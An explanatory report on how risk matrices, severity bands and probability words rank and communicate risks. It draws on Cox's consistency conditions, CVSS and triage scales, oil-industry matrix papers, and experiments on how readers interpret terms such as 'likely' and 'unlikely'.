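Different weights could have had the same effect without any new facts. Moving five percentage points of weight from cross-sector dependency to information impact would have made the original total 66.25. The weights are policy decisions about what matters, which a government can reasonably make, but the decimal places in the total don't mean that the government measured them.

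Adding up the factors also lets a mild answer on one offset a serious answer on another. With these weights, an intruder's location could add at most 15 points, even if the intruder was in a safety system that people's lives depended on. An analyst who saw only the total would miss the serious answer, so the separate answers are worth keeping, as with the military's risk codes.

Ratings also depend on what counts as one incident. OSCE notes that the US scheme considers whether incidents are connected and how to combine them when they belong to a campaign. Without such a rule, twenty small intrusions by one attacker could each be rated Low, the same problem as accident splitting.

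### Bands for software flaws

Security teams also have to rank flaws that attackers may not have exploited yet. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, using a formula that covers how an attacker could exploit it and what damage would follow. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), which compares four scoring systems, lists the bands as Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

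The CVSS bands get narrower towards the top. Low contains 39 possible scores, Medium 30, High 20 and Critical 11. A difference of 0.1 at a border can matter a great deal if a company has promised to fix every High flaw within a month. CVSS sets no deadlines, so the organisation using the score has to add its own. The score also doesn't measure the likelihood of an attack, since a flaw can be easy to exploit and still attract no attackers.

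CISA has another scheme for vulnerabilities, with bands named after what the organisation should do. CISA recommends fixing an "Attend" flaw sooner than the standard update timeline and an "Act" flaw as soon as possible, with senior leaders involved in the response. Part of the assessment is a small matrix with no likelihood axis. Its axes are the affected system's importance to the organisation's mission and the possible harm to the public. If the system is essential, or the public harm would be irreversible, the result is High regardless of the other axis. A mild rating on one axis therefore can't offset an extreme rating on the other, as it could in a weighted sum.

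### Checking the deadlines afterwards

Most of these schemes tie each band to an action, so someone will notice the consequences of putting a case in the wrong band. If a nurse decides that a doctor must see a patient within ten minutes, the hospital knows within the hour whether that happened, whereas a probability rating of "rare" is hard to disprove.

The number of cases matters just as much, because a service that handles many calls can see the effect of changing how it answers them within weeks. England had about 2,500 Category 1 incidents a day in February. AIHW, Australia's national health statistics agency, publishes the proportion of emergency patients seen on time in each triage category, and reports that the overall proportion has risen over the past five years.

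A hospital can meet its triage deadlines even if it puts patients in the wrong categories. If nurses put category 3 patients in category 4, the hospital's punctuality will improve, because it has an hour to see them instead of half an hour. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine therefore wants similar hospitals to compare how many patients they place in each category, and how many of those patients die or need intensive care. A hospital with unusually many deaths in category 4 is probably underestimating how urgent its patients are. This check works for triage, but it needs thousands of cases with known outcomes, so it could not work for a category of event that has never occurred.

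### What happens at the edge of a deadline

People have much less reason to hurry once a deadline has passed, though how much less depends partly on how performance is measured. If nine in ten ambulances arrive within 15 minutes, the service meets its 90th-centile standard whether the rest take 16 minutes or two hours. Its average response time would differ by more than ten minutes between those two cases. England sensibly uses both the 90th centile and the average for Categories 1 and 2, because leaving late calls to wait even longer raises a service's average.

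Response times also depend on when the clock starts and stops. In the Australasian scale, "immediately" means two minutes or less for reporting purposes, according to Aristotle Metadata, a registry of data definitions. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine stops the clock when the patient first has contact with staff, including nurses, who are following an approved treatment protocol. A hospital can therefore improve its figures by having nurses start such protocols earlier. Patients benefit if the nurse begins useful treatment, but less so if they then wait two hours for a doctor. Cyber incident reporting has a similar weakness in when the clock starts. The one-hour limit runs from when the security team identifies the incident, so an agency that takes six months to notice an intruder can still report on time.

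Governments can also change a band's time limit. In January 2023, when average Category 2 response times were far above the permanent 18-minute target, the NHS added a temporary target of 30 minutes. The February 2026 average of 28 minutes 57 seconds met the temporary target but missed the permanent one by almost 11 minutes. An easier target may motivate crews who could not meet the harder one, but it does not change how long a stroke patient can safely wait.

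The best-known evidence on behaviour near a deadline comes from England's emergency departments, which have a target to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) compared waiting times in hospital records with an estimate of what they would have been without the target. They found that departures bunched just before the four-hour mark. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, which raised costs, and some of those admissions were probably made more to meet the target than to help the patient.

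Even so, the target seems to have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues estimated that, for the patients it affected, waits fell by about 20 minutes and mortality by about 14%. They attributed the fall in deaths mainly to the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions. Their comparison depends on an estimated pattern because they had no group of similar English hospitals without the target, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A target can distort decisions near its edge and still do more good than harm. Researchers could assess this target's overall effect because millions of patients had passed through the system.

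## When does a matrix rank risks wrongly?

A matrix ranks two risks wrongly if it gives the higher level to the one with the smaller expected loss. Expected loss isn't the only sensible measure, but anyone can check it with arithmetic. In 2008, Cox used expected loss to work out how a designer would have to colour a matrix to make even its extreme levels reliable.

### Three conditions for the colours

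Suppose a company rates possible losses of up to $1 million in a three-by-three matrix with equal bands. The borders lie at probabilities of one third and two thirds, and at losses of about $333,000 and $667,000. Green is the lowest risk level, yellow is the middle and red is the highest.

Cox's least demanding condition is weak consistency, which requires every risk in a red cell to have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell. A matrix breaks this condition whenever a red cell shares an edge with a green one. If the centre cell were red and the cell to its left were green, a 65% chance of losing $330,000 (an expected loss of $214,500) would be green, while a 35% chance of losing $340,000 (an expected loss of $119,000) would be red.

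Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that goes through the proofs, explains the problem with a curve that joins all risks with the same expected loss. The curve slopes downwards because a larger loss must be less likely to keep the product the same. Cell borders are vertical or horizontal, so the curve cuts across the edge shared by a green cell and a red cell, leaving part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it.

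Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the row with the lowest likelihood. That row includes probabilities down to zero, so even its right-hand cell contains risks with tiny expected losses. In this example, the bottom-left cell is green and includes a 30% chance of losing $300,000, an expected loss of $90,000. The bottom-right cell includes a 5% chance of losing $900,000, an expected loss of $45,000. If the designer coloured the bottom-right cell red because its losses are so large, a red risk would have half the expected loss of a green one. For the same reason, the column with the lowest severity can't contain red cells. Red and green cells also can't share an edge, so the matrix needs at least three colours.

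The next condition, betweenness, is that a small increase in both likelihood and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red. A two-by-two matrix can't satisfy it because the green and red cells meet at a corner. The caravan park's matrix fails too, since it rates a 0.9% chance of nine deaths Low and a 1.1% chance of ten deaths High. It narrowly satisfies weak consistency, because expected deaths are always below 0.09 in a Low cell and at least 0.1 in a High one.

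The last condition, consistent colouring, is based on the idea that risks with equal expected losses should have the same colour. No matrix can do this fully, because the curves of equal expected loss don't follow the cell borders, so Cox requires it only for red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. It is green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in any red cell. A cell gets an intermediate colour if it lies between red and green or overlaps with both.

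Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three matrix satisfies all three conditions:

| Likelihood | Loss up to $333,000 | $333,000 to $667,000 | $667,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 67% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 33% to 67% | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Below 33% | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one such pattern. Its left column and bottom row are green, the four cells in the top-right corner are red, and the other five are yellow. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reports two such patterns for a five-by-five matrix with equal bands.

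Even these patterns rank some risks wrongly. In the three-by-three matrix above, a 30% chance of losing $900,000 is green, with an expected loss of $270,000, while a 35% chance of losing $350,000 is yellow, with an expected loss of $122,500. The conditions guarantee only that red risks are worse than green ones. A manager could reasonably object to giving a 30% chance of the worst possible loss the lowest level, but with equal bands, consistency requires it.

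### How many comparisons can be trusted

Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly selected pairs of hazards. If hazards are spread evenly over the nine cells of the three-by-three matrix, two random hazards have the same colour 43% of the time, so the colours can't rank them. In another 44% of pairs, exactly one hazard is yellow, and yellow overlaps in expected loss with both red and green. Only the remaining 12% of pairs, with one red and one green hazard, are certain to be in the right order. Real lists usually have fewer red hazards. If one hazard in twenty is red and half are green, only 5% of pairs are certain to be in the right order.

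Among the other 95%, many of the pairs with one yellow hazard will be in the right order, but a manager can't tell which ones from the colours alone.

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, objects that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. That is wrong if the probabilities and losses are known, since every pair can then be ranked by multiplying probability by loss, but it is closer to the truth if the estimates are so rough that the possible expected losses overlap.

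### When the worst harms are the rarest

A matrix can also do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be less likely. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which a two-by-two matrix rates a risk High if likelihood and severity are both high, Medium if only one is, and Low if neither is. The likelihood of each hazard equals a constant minus its severity.

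Suppose that the constant is 0.75, that severity is measured in millions of dollars, and that the borders between low and high are at 50% and $500,000:

| Risk | Expected loss | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of losing $50,000 | $35,000 | Medium |
| 35% chance of losing $400,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| 5% chance of losing $700,000 | $35,000 | Medium |

Along this line, the expected loss is below $125,000 for every Medium risk and above $125,000 for every Low risk. A manager who dealt with Medium risks before Low ones would choose the smaller risk every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The problem disappears if the more likely harms are also the more severe ones, because moving to a higher row and column then always means a higher expected loss.

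Negative correlation between probability and severity is probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many, if not most, situations where people use a matrix, because organisations have already worked to make the most serious harms rare.

They looked for its effects in data on 12 infections that a blood transfusion could transmit. They took the frequency of each infection from Canadian records for 1987 to 1996, mostly of blood donors, and gave each a severity score from 10 to 100,000, using criteria adapted from the NHS matrix. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Even so, every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low. Epstein-Barr virus, which was very common but had a low severity score, was rated medium, with a risk of 90. The risks rated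 low varied about a thousandfold, from about 0.003 to 3 for TT virus.

Vatanpour and colleagues got a wrong ranking only after generating four artificial hazards from the trend in their data. Two of these got medium ratings with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, lower than that of TT virus. The researchers concluded that the fault was real but had a limited effect in this case. Their logarithmic bands probably helped, since the real risks differed by a factor of about 35,000. Hazards with similar expected losses would have been a harder test.

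### Two mistakes in the military matrix

The risk levels of MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard, satisfy weak consistency if we count only financial losses. A High risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and a Low risk has one below $1,000. The levels in between are much less reliable:

| Risk | Code | Level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million | 1D | Serious | $20 |
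| 0.9% chance of losing $900,000 | 3C | Medium | $8,100 |

The risk with the higher level has about 1/400 of the expected loss, yet it needs a more senior signature.

This ranking would be correct only if very large losses did far more harm than their size in dollars suggests. Losing $10 million is losing about 11 times as much money as losing $900,000, but it would have to be more than 4,500 times as bad.

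A matrix can also rank High risks wrongly. A 50% chance of losing $90,000 is rated Medium, with an expected loss of $45,000, while a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million is rated High, with an expected loss of $10,000.

The matrix also gives the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. A 1-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $10. A 0.09% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $900,000, which is 90,000 times as much. Both risks have the code 1D and the level Serious. Their likelihoods differ by a factor of 900 but fall in the same wide Remote band, and their losses differ by a factor of 100 but fall in the same open-ended Catastrophic category.

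Krisper repeats an example by Cox that uses the 1993 version of the standard and involves no money. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating. The one-ounce spill counts as negligible and gets a Medium rating, while the ten-pound spill counts as marginal or critical and gets a High rating. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. This happens because the assessor rates severity per spill and puts both machines in the same frequency band, although one spills 840 times as often as the other.

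### Arithmetic on ranks

Krisper lists 24 problems in the use of risk matrices, including multiplying the ranks of the row and column, as NHS hospitals do. Krisper accepts that some of the others also affect numerical methods. For example, an assessor with a good simulation can still forget an important cause of accidents, and may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right.

Multiplying ranks, however, is a problem specific to ordinal scales. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" makes no sense, but it seems natural once someone has replaced the words with 3 and 2. The result then depends on which numbers they chose. If the lowest likelihood rank is 0 instead of 1, every risk in that row scores zero, even one that would kill everyone on the site. If a small change in an estimate moves a risk from rank 1 to rank 2, its score doubles.

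Sums of ranks follow expected loss on logarithmic scales like the International Maritime Organization's, so Krisper goes too far in arguing that adding ranks has no mathematical basis. Multiplying ranks on those scales has no such justification. Adding and multiplying can also give different priorities, contrary to Talbot's claim. Adding puts a risk with ranks 1 and 5 (sum 6) above one with ranks 2 and 3 (sum 5), but multiplying reverses the order (products 5 and 6).

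The ranking can also depend on how likelihood and consequence are weighted. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) examines a US Army matrix that scores each cell as a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence. The Army didn't explain the weights. With these weights, an "almost certain" and "serious" event scores 3.8 and a "highly likely" and "catastrophic" one scores 4.0, although both cells are red. Swapping the weights reverses the order, because the first score rises to 4.2 and the second stays at 4.0.

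### Thirty papers from the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for these faults in how oil and gas engineers recommend using matrices. They searched OnePetro, a database of petroleum engineering papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. Of the 407 that remained after they removed those from before 2000, 68 both promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30. These 30 papers are a good guide to what the industry presented as good practice, but they can't show how often companies that use matrices make the same mistakes.

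All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a yellow risk could have a larger expected loss than a red one. The researchers compare a 5% chance of losing $250 million, which is yellow, with a 45% chance of losing $25 million, which is red. The yellow risk has an expected loss of $12.5 million, and the red one has an expected loss of $11.25 million.

The most striking result concerns the direction of the scale. Five of the papers gave the worst band the lowest number, while most gave it the highest. Thomas and colleagues took a published drilling example with three possible outcomes and scored it both ways on scales from 1 to 6. The losses below are the midpoints they used, and the expected losses follow from them:

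| Outcome | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2nd) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) |

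The blowout has the largest expected loss, but it comes last under the more common numbering and first under the other. To reverse a six-point scale, a designer replaces each rank r with 7 − r. If the original ranks are a and b, the new product is:

(7 − a)(7 − b) = 49 − 7(a + b) + ab

The new order therefore depends on the sum of the old ranks as well as their product, so it may not be the reverse of the old one. Adding the ranks avoids this problem, because the new sum is 14 − (a + b), which always reverses the order.

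Thomas and colleagues then kept the numbering in which 6 is worst and changed the width of the likelihood bands. The lowest band always ended at 1%, and each further limit was a fixed multiple of the one before. Small changes in this multiple were enough to change the ranking:

| Multiple | Severe loss of fluid | Well-control problem | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | Joint 2nd | 1st | Joint 2nd |
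| 2.20 | Joint 1st | 3rd | Joint 1st |
| 2.25 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

Between 2.20 and 2.25, one border between likelihood bands moves from 4.84% to 5.06%. This puts the blowout's 5% likelihood in a lower band, and the blowout drops from joint first to last. Changing the severity bands in the same way did not change the ranking with this numbering.

The researchers used a "lie factor" to measure how far scores distort the quantities behind them. It divides the percentage growth in a quantity by the percentage growth in its score. Between the "moderate" and "major" bands in the drilling example, the midpoint loss rises 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, while the score rises 33%, from 3 to 4, which gives a lie factor of 11.4. Any logarithmic scale with ranks from 1 to 6 will have a high lie factor, so this is a problem only if people multiply the ranks or take a 4 to be only a third worse than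 a 3.

Assessors may also leave much of the matrix unused. In the six papers that listed more than 15 outcomes each, 83% of likelihood scores and 52% of consequence scores were in the middle of the scale. Thomas and colleagues see this as a sign that people avoid extreme ratings. That may be part of the reason, but an ordinary list of drilling hazards may also contain few extreme ones, and the two explanations can't be separated using these papers. In either case, a five-point scale works more like a three-point scale when most risks score 2, 3 or 4.

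### The case for keeping the matrix

Cox concluded in 2008 that people should use risk matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgments embedded in them. Cox didn't recommend abolishing matrices, and Talbot quotes Cox as saying that they are too widespread and convenient for that to be an attractive option.

Talbot, who helped to build risk-assessment software, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop focused and gets people to discuss their risks, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. A risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. In Talbot's hypothetical example, a group rates the risk that someone slips on water from a leaking kitchen pipe. They first call it unlikely, but because the matrix requires a likelihood, they check the incident reports, find more than seven cases in ten years and raise the rating.

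That is a benefit, and it doesn't depend on the colours. But the same example supports Cox's criticism that a company can't allocate money well on the basis of risk levels. The leak is still rated low after the discussion, but a plumber is cheap, so the company should fix it before many higher-rated risks that would be very expensive to reduce. Neither axis of a matrix shows the cost of a remedy. Talbot accepts this and recommends comparing costs and benefits separately.

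Talbot argues that a matrix works well when each risk statement names the consequence, asset, source and event, and when likelihood and consequence are clearly defined. Independent teams would then be likely to reach similar rankings. This is plausible, but Talbot offers no experiment to support it. Ball and Watt, whom defenders of matrices sometimes cite, found that different people gave vastly different ratings, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's methods. They concluded that matrices might not reliably show which hazards matter most. The food safety guidance is less negative, noting that a matrix structures an assessment and makes it easier for others to see what the assessor did.

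In a later reply to critics, Talbot compares testing a poorly defined matrix in isolation to studying a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug. The comparison is partly fair, because worked examples of wrong rankings prove that a matrix can mislead but don't show how often one has led to a worse decision. Evidence of benefits is just as scarce. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study in which matrices improved risk-management decisions, though they accepted that any method that starts a discussion of risks will help. Krisper cites a warning from Douglas Hubbard, a well-known critic of matrices, that people may feel they have achieved something simply because they have talked about risk.

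The critics' alternative takes more work. In Wall's example of earthquake damage over 20 years, analysts would simulate the number and strength of earthquakes, convert them into repair costs and then apply a function that describes how strongly the decision-maker dislikes losses beyond a chosen reference point. The resulting risk is significant if the reference point is 20, but not if it is above about 27.8. The result therefore also depends on a personal preference, although users can at least see that preference and change it.

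Thomas and colleagues reply that they don't have to offer an alternative, just as a doctor could have rejected bloodletting without knowing a better treatment. But an organisation with 200 hazards and one safety team still has to choose which hazards to address first, so it is more useful to ask how much a better matrix design can reduce the errors.

### What better bands can repair

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales on both axes. We can test this advice on the military examples by making every band cover a factor of ten. Let likelihood rank 1 run from 1 in a million to 10 in a million, and continue in steps of ten up to rank 6, which runs from 10% to 100%. Let severity rank 1 run from $100,000 to $1 million, and rank 5 from $1 billion to $10 billion. Adding the ranks then gives:

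| Risk | Expected loss | Ranks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million | $10 | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| 2-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million | $20 | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| 0.9% chance of losing $900,000 | $8,100 | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| 0.09% chance of losing $1 billion | $900,000 | 3 + 5 | 8 |

The reversed ranking is gone, and the two risks that shared a cell are now four points apart. Because the ranks are added, the ranking no longer depends on the direction of the scale. A designer can also correct most of the colour errors at the extremes by following Cox's conditions, and reduce disagreements between assessors by setting the exposure period and defining every band.

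Two risks with the same sum can still differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100. A risk can also have almost ten times the expected loss of another whose sum is one point higher. For example, a 9-in-a-million chance of losing $90 million has a sum of 4 and an expected loss of $810, while a 0.11% chance of losing $110,000 has a sum of 5 and an expected loss of $121. The order is certain to be right only if the sums differ by at least two points.

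Narrower bands reduce these errors. If each band covered a factor of about 3.2 instead of ten, the expected losses of two risks with the same sum could differ by a factor of at most ten, and the matrix could rank a risk above another whose expected loss was at most about 3.2 times larger. But adding bands never removes all the errors, because every cell still covers a range of expected losses and its borders cut across the curves of equal loss. Narrow bands also help only if the assessor knows enough to choose between them. If the designer then groups the sums into three or four colours, much of the range compression returns.

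Negative correlation between probability and severity remains a problem, though a milder one. If every hazard on a list is ten times rarer than the one before and ten times worse, they all have the same sum, so the matrix can't rank them, but it no longer puts them in the wrong order. Vatanpour and colleagues quote Levine's similar conclusion that matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" for such hazards.

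When bands are defined in numbers and not only in words, an assessor who can choose the right ones already has enough information to avoid most of these ranking errors. If the assessor puts a risk at 1% to 10% and $1 million to $10 million, they can multiply a middle value from each band, such as 3% and $3 million, to get a rough expected loss of $90,000. This takes a few seconds longer than reading a colour, and the assessor can then rank the whole list by expected loss and use the grid for discussion.

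## Do numerical bands help people understand one another?

Multiplying middle values from two bands gives a useful answer only if people agree on what the bands mean and on which bands a risk belongs in. A minister who reads that an attack is "unlikely" may imagine a 5% chance when the analyst meant 40%. Two nurses can know how their hospital defines "moderate harm" and still disagree about whether a patient suffered it. Putting numbers beside the words does a lot to prevent misreadings like the minister's, but much less to get two raters to choose the same band.

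### One word on four scales

ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two fixed sets of terms. Mandel and Irwin, in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, list the band for each term, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). NATO, Britain's Defence Intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have similar scales with different numbers:

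| Organisation | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 20% to 45% | 55% to 80% |
| NATO (2016 doctrine) | 10% to 40% | 60% to 90% |
| UK Defence Intelligence (as of 2015) | 15% to 20% | 55% to 70% |
| IPCC | Below 33% | Above 66% |

The British and IPCC figures come from Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They found that the British and American scales differed on every term, which they thought could cause trouble in joint military operations. A British analyst who wrote "unlikely" meant a chance of at most 20%, but an American reader using the American scale would have read it as at least 20%. A standards catalogue now lists the 2016 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* as inactive, so its bands may have changed.

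The differences between professions are larger. "Remote" means 1% to 5% on the American intelligence scale, but less than 1 in 1,000 in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard. An engineer and an intelligence analyst in the same department could therefore use the word for chances that differ by a factor of ten or more. The intelligence scale also has no term for chances below 1%, so an analyst cannot use it to describe a 1-in-10,000 chance.

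Intelligence agencies have known about the problem for decades. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped found the agency's estimates office, wrote that analysts had a duty to find language that conveyed an exact judgment to the reader. In an early survey that the CIA published, analysts and policy officers both put "unlikely" at 20% and "almost certainly" at 90%, but they disagreed about "next few years", for which 19% chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four and 34% chose two to five. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA.

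### What readers make of the words

David Budescu and colleagues gave readers sentences from IPCC reports, such as one that called more frequent heat waves "very likely". Some readers had a link to the official table of terms, while others saw the numerical band in brackets after the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. Readers opened the table only about one time in eight. In one experiment, the ranges readers gave overlapped with the official bands by an average of 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with the brackets. In another, readers' best estimates fell inside the official band 21% of the time with words alone, 19% with the table and 30% with brackets.

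Even the better figures are poor, perhaps partly because IPCC bands are nested. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, including what the panel would also call "very likely", but a reader could easily assume that it stops at 90%. Readers' politics and their beliefs about climate change also affected their answers.

Wintle and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the probability scale used by US intelligence agencies, whose bands don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability its writers might have had in mind. One group saw only the words. The others could also see the numerical band in a linked table, in a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, or in brackets in the text, depending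 on the group.

The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official band by the total span of the two. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the official band is 5% to 20%. The overlap runs from 5% to 15%, or 10 points, and the total span from 1% to 20%, or 19 points. The agreement is 10/19, or 53%.

Mandel and Irwin thought this too harsh. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% to 75% is entirely inside the official 55% to 80%, but scores only 60% for being more precise than the scale. They reanalysed the data by asking what share of the reader's own range lay inside the official band, which gives that reader 100%. Their measure is arguably too kind, since a reader who takes "likely" to mean exactly 56% also scores 100%, even if the writer meant 79%. The ranking of the formats was much the same either way:

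| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimate inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Mouse-over box | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Band in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The last column gives Wintle and colleagues' own figures. By their measure, brackets doubled the overlap, while the table, which is closest to what intelligence agencies do, added only seven points. Fewer than half of the people given a link to the table clicked on it, and those who did used it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Counting only the people who used the table at least once raised the overlap to 44%, still far below the result for brackets. A matrix that uses words on its axes and defines them in an appendix probably has the same weakness.

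The researchers showed people a number and then asked them for a number, so people could have scored well by copying. This makes the success of the brackets less impressive than it looks. The experiment shows that readers notice a band when it is in front of them, but it can't show whether the band would help them make better decisions.

Words for low probabilities also caused more disagreement than words for high ones. Best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had standard deviations of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". When participants saw the terms on their own, they also gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official scale does. This is a problem for anyone writing about rare catastrophes, who needs these words. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may have to be reserved for the most extreme bands, such as 0%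 to 1%.

People also interpret the same probability word differently depending on how severe the outcome is, which is a problem for matrices. A reader may take "unlikely" to mean one probability for an infection and another for a death. Even weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, interpret those phrases differently when the context changes.

### Words, numbers or both

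If the number conveys most of the meaning, a writer could leave out the word. Mandel and Irwin tested this in another experiment, with 1,202 participants and NATO's scale. Everyone read the scale, then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half of them would survive (or, in another version, die) as "likely" or "unlikely", as a numerical band, or as both.

On all three measures of agreement, numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words, and both worked better than words alone. With words alone, people who had read the scale moments earlier gave a median estimate of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely".

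Much of this came from people who answered 50% whatever the word was. They were at least six times as common among those who read only words as among those who read only numbers. About 11% of the words-only group gave 50%, or very nearly 50%, as their best, lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% in the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people can't translate a word into a number. Some participants may also have simply repeated the only quantity in the words-only forecast, "half of these civilians". When the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" moved into the correct bands, but agreement was still worse with words alone.

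The experiment also compared two groups who saw only words in the forecast. One had read a version of NATO's scale without numbers, much like a matrix whose rows have only verbal labels, and the other had read the full scale. The full scale raised the average overlap from 33% to 40%, but made no significant difference to how close people's best estimates were. Defining a word with a band is therefore worth doing, but most of the benefit is lost if the forecast itself gives only the word.

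Readers can also misread a numerical band in brackets. If an analyst writes that an attack is "likely (55% to 80%)", the band defines the word "likely", but a reader may mistake it for the analyst's uncertainty about this attack. The analyst might believe the chance is between 75% and 85%, a range that spans two terms. Mandel and Irwin therefore prefer to drop the words and give a range for each judgment. An assessor who has to pick one row of a matrix has the same problem, and could solve it by writing the estimated range beside the cell.

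Writers may be harder to persuade than readers. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and thinks it is poorly suited to the quick emails and phone calls in which analysts do some of their best work. The contributor also says analysts are "quite unlikely" to consult the scale, and defines this as less than 30% of the time, a range that does not match any of the scale's bands.

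Resistance to numerical probabilities can fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, from 2004 to 2011, put numbers such as 1/10 beside its verbal judgments. Its members disliked this at first, partly because percentages might seem to come from a scientific calculation, but they got used to it. The head of the trial reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments.

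### Fitting the bands to the reader

Committees usually choose the bands, and readers then have to learn them. Ho and colleagues instead fitted the bands to what people already took the words to mean. In one version, they plotted everyone's best estimates for each word and put the border between neighbouring words where their curves crossed. In the other, they also used each person's lowest and highest values to work out how well each probability matched each word, then assigned each probability to the best match.

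Researchers fitted numerical bands to climate probability phrases using the answers of about 340 Americans, then tested the bands on Australians and Britons. Only about a quarter of participants' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's official bands, even though participants could look those bands up, compared with between 40% and 50% for the fitted bands. The two sets of bands differed most at the ends of the scale. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%, whereas the fitted band ran up to 15%. "Very likely" began at 65% or 75% in the fitted bands, instead of the IPCC's 90%.

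The gain was larger among professionals. Ho and colleagues fitted a second scale to the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. On average, 79% of the British analysts' judgments fell inside the bands that used the full set of answers, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the official British one. The exact figures are uncertain with so few analysts, but the improvement is large. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the American scale than to their own.

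Some of this improvement comes from making bands wider. A band from 0% to 100% would contain every answer but convey no information about the probability. The fitted band for "very unlikely" contains more answers partly because it is wider, so fitted bands may suit weather and politics better than reactor accidents.

The analysts' answers for "remote chance" show that ordinary usage poorly serves people who deal with rare events. When asked which probability best fitted the phrase, the Canadians answered 23% on average and the British 17%. They could choose only multiples of 10%, so nobody could have answered 1 in 1,000, but they could have answered 0%. If an engineer tells such a reader that an explosion is a remote possibility, the reader may think it hundreds of times more likely than the engineer meant.

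### Reading a matrix

A matrix conveys more information than a sentence does, because the reader has to compare two risks on two axes at once. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested how well people do this in two online experiments with 2,699 participants (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021). The experiments used imaginary flood risks, and the five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, came from the UK National Risk Register. Each step up an axis meant a roughly fivefold increase.

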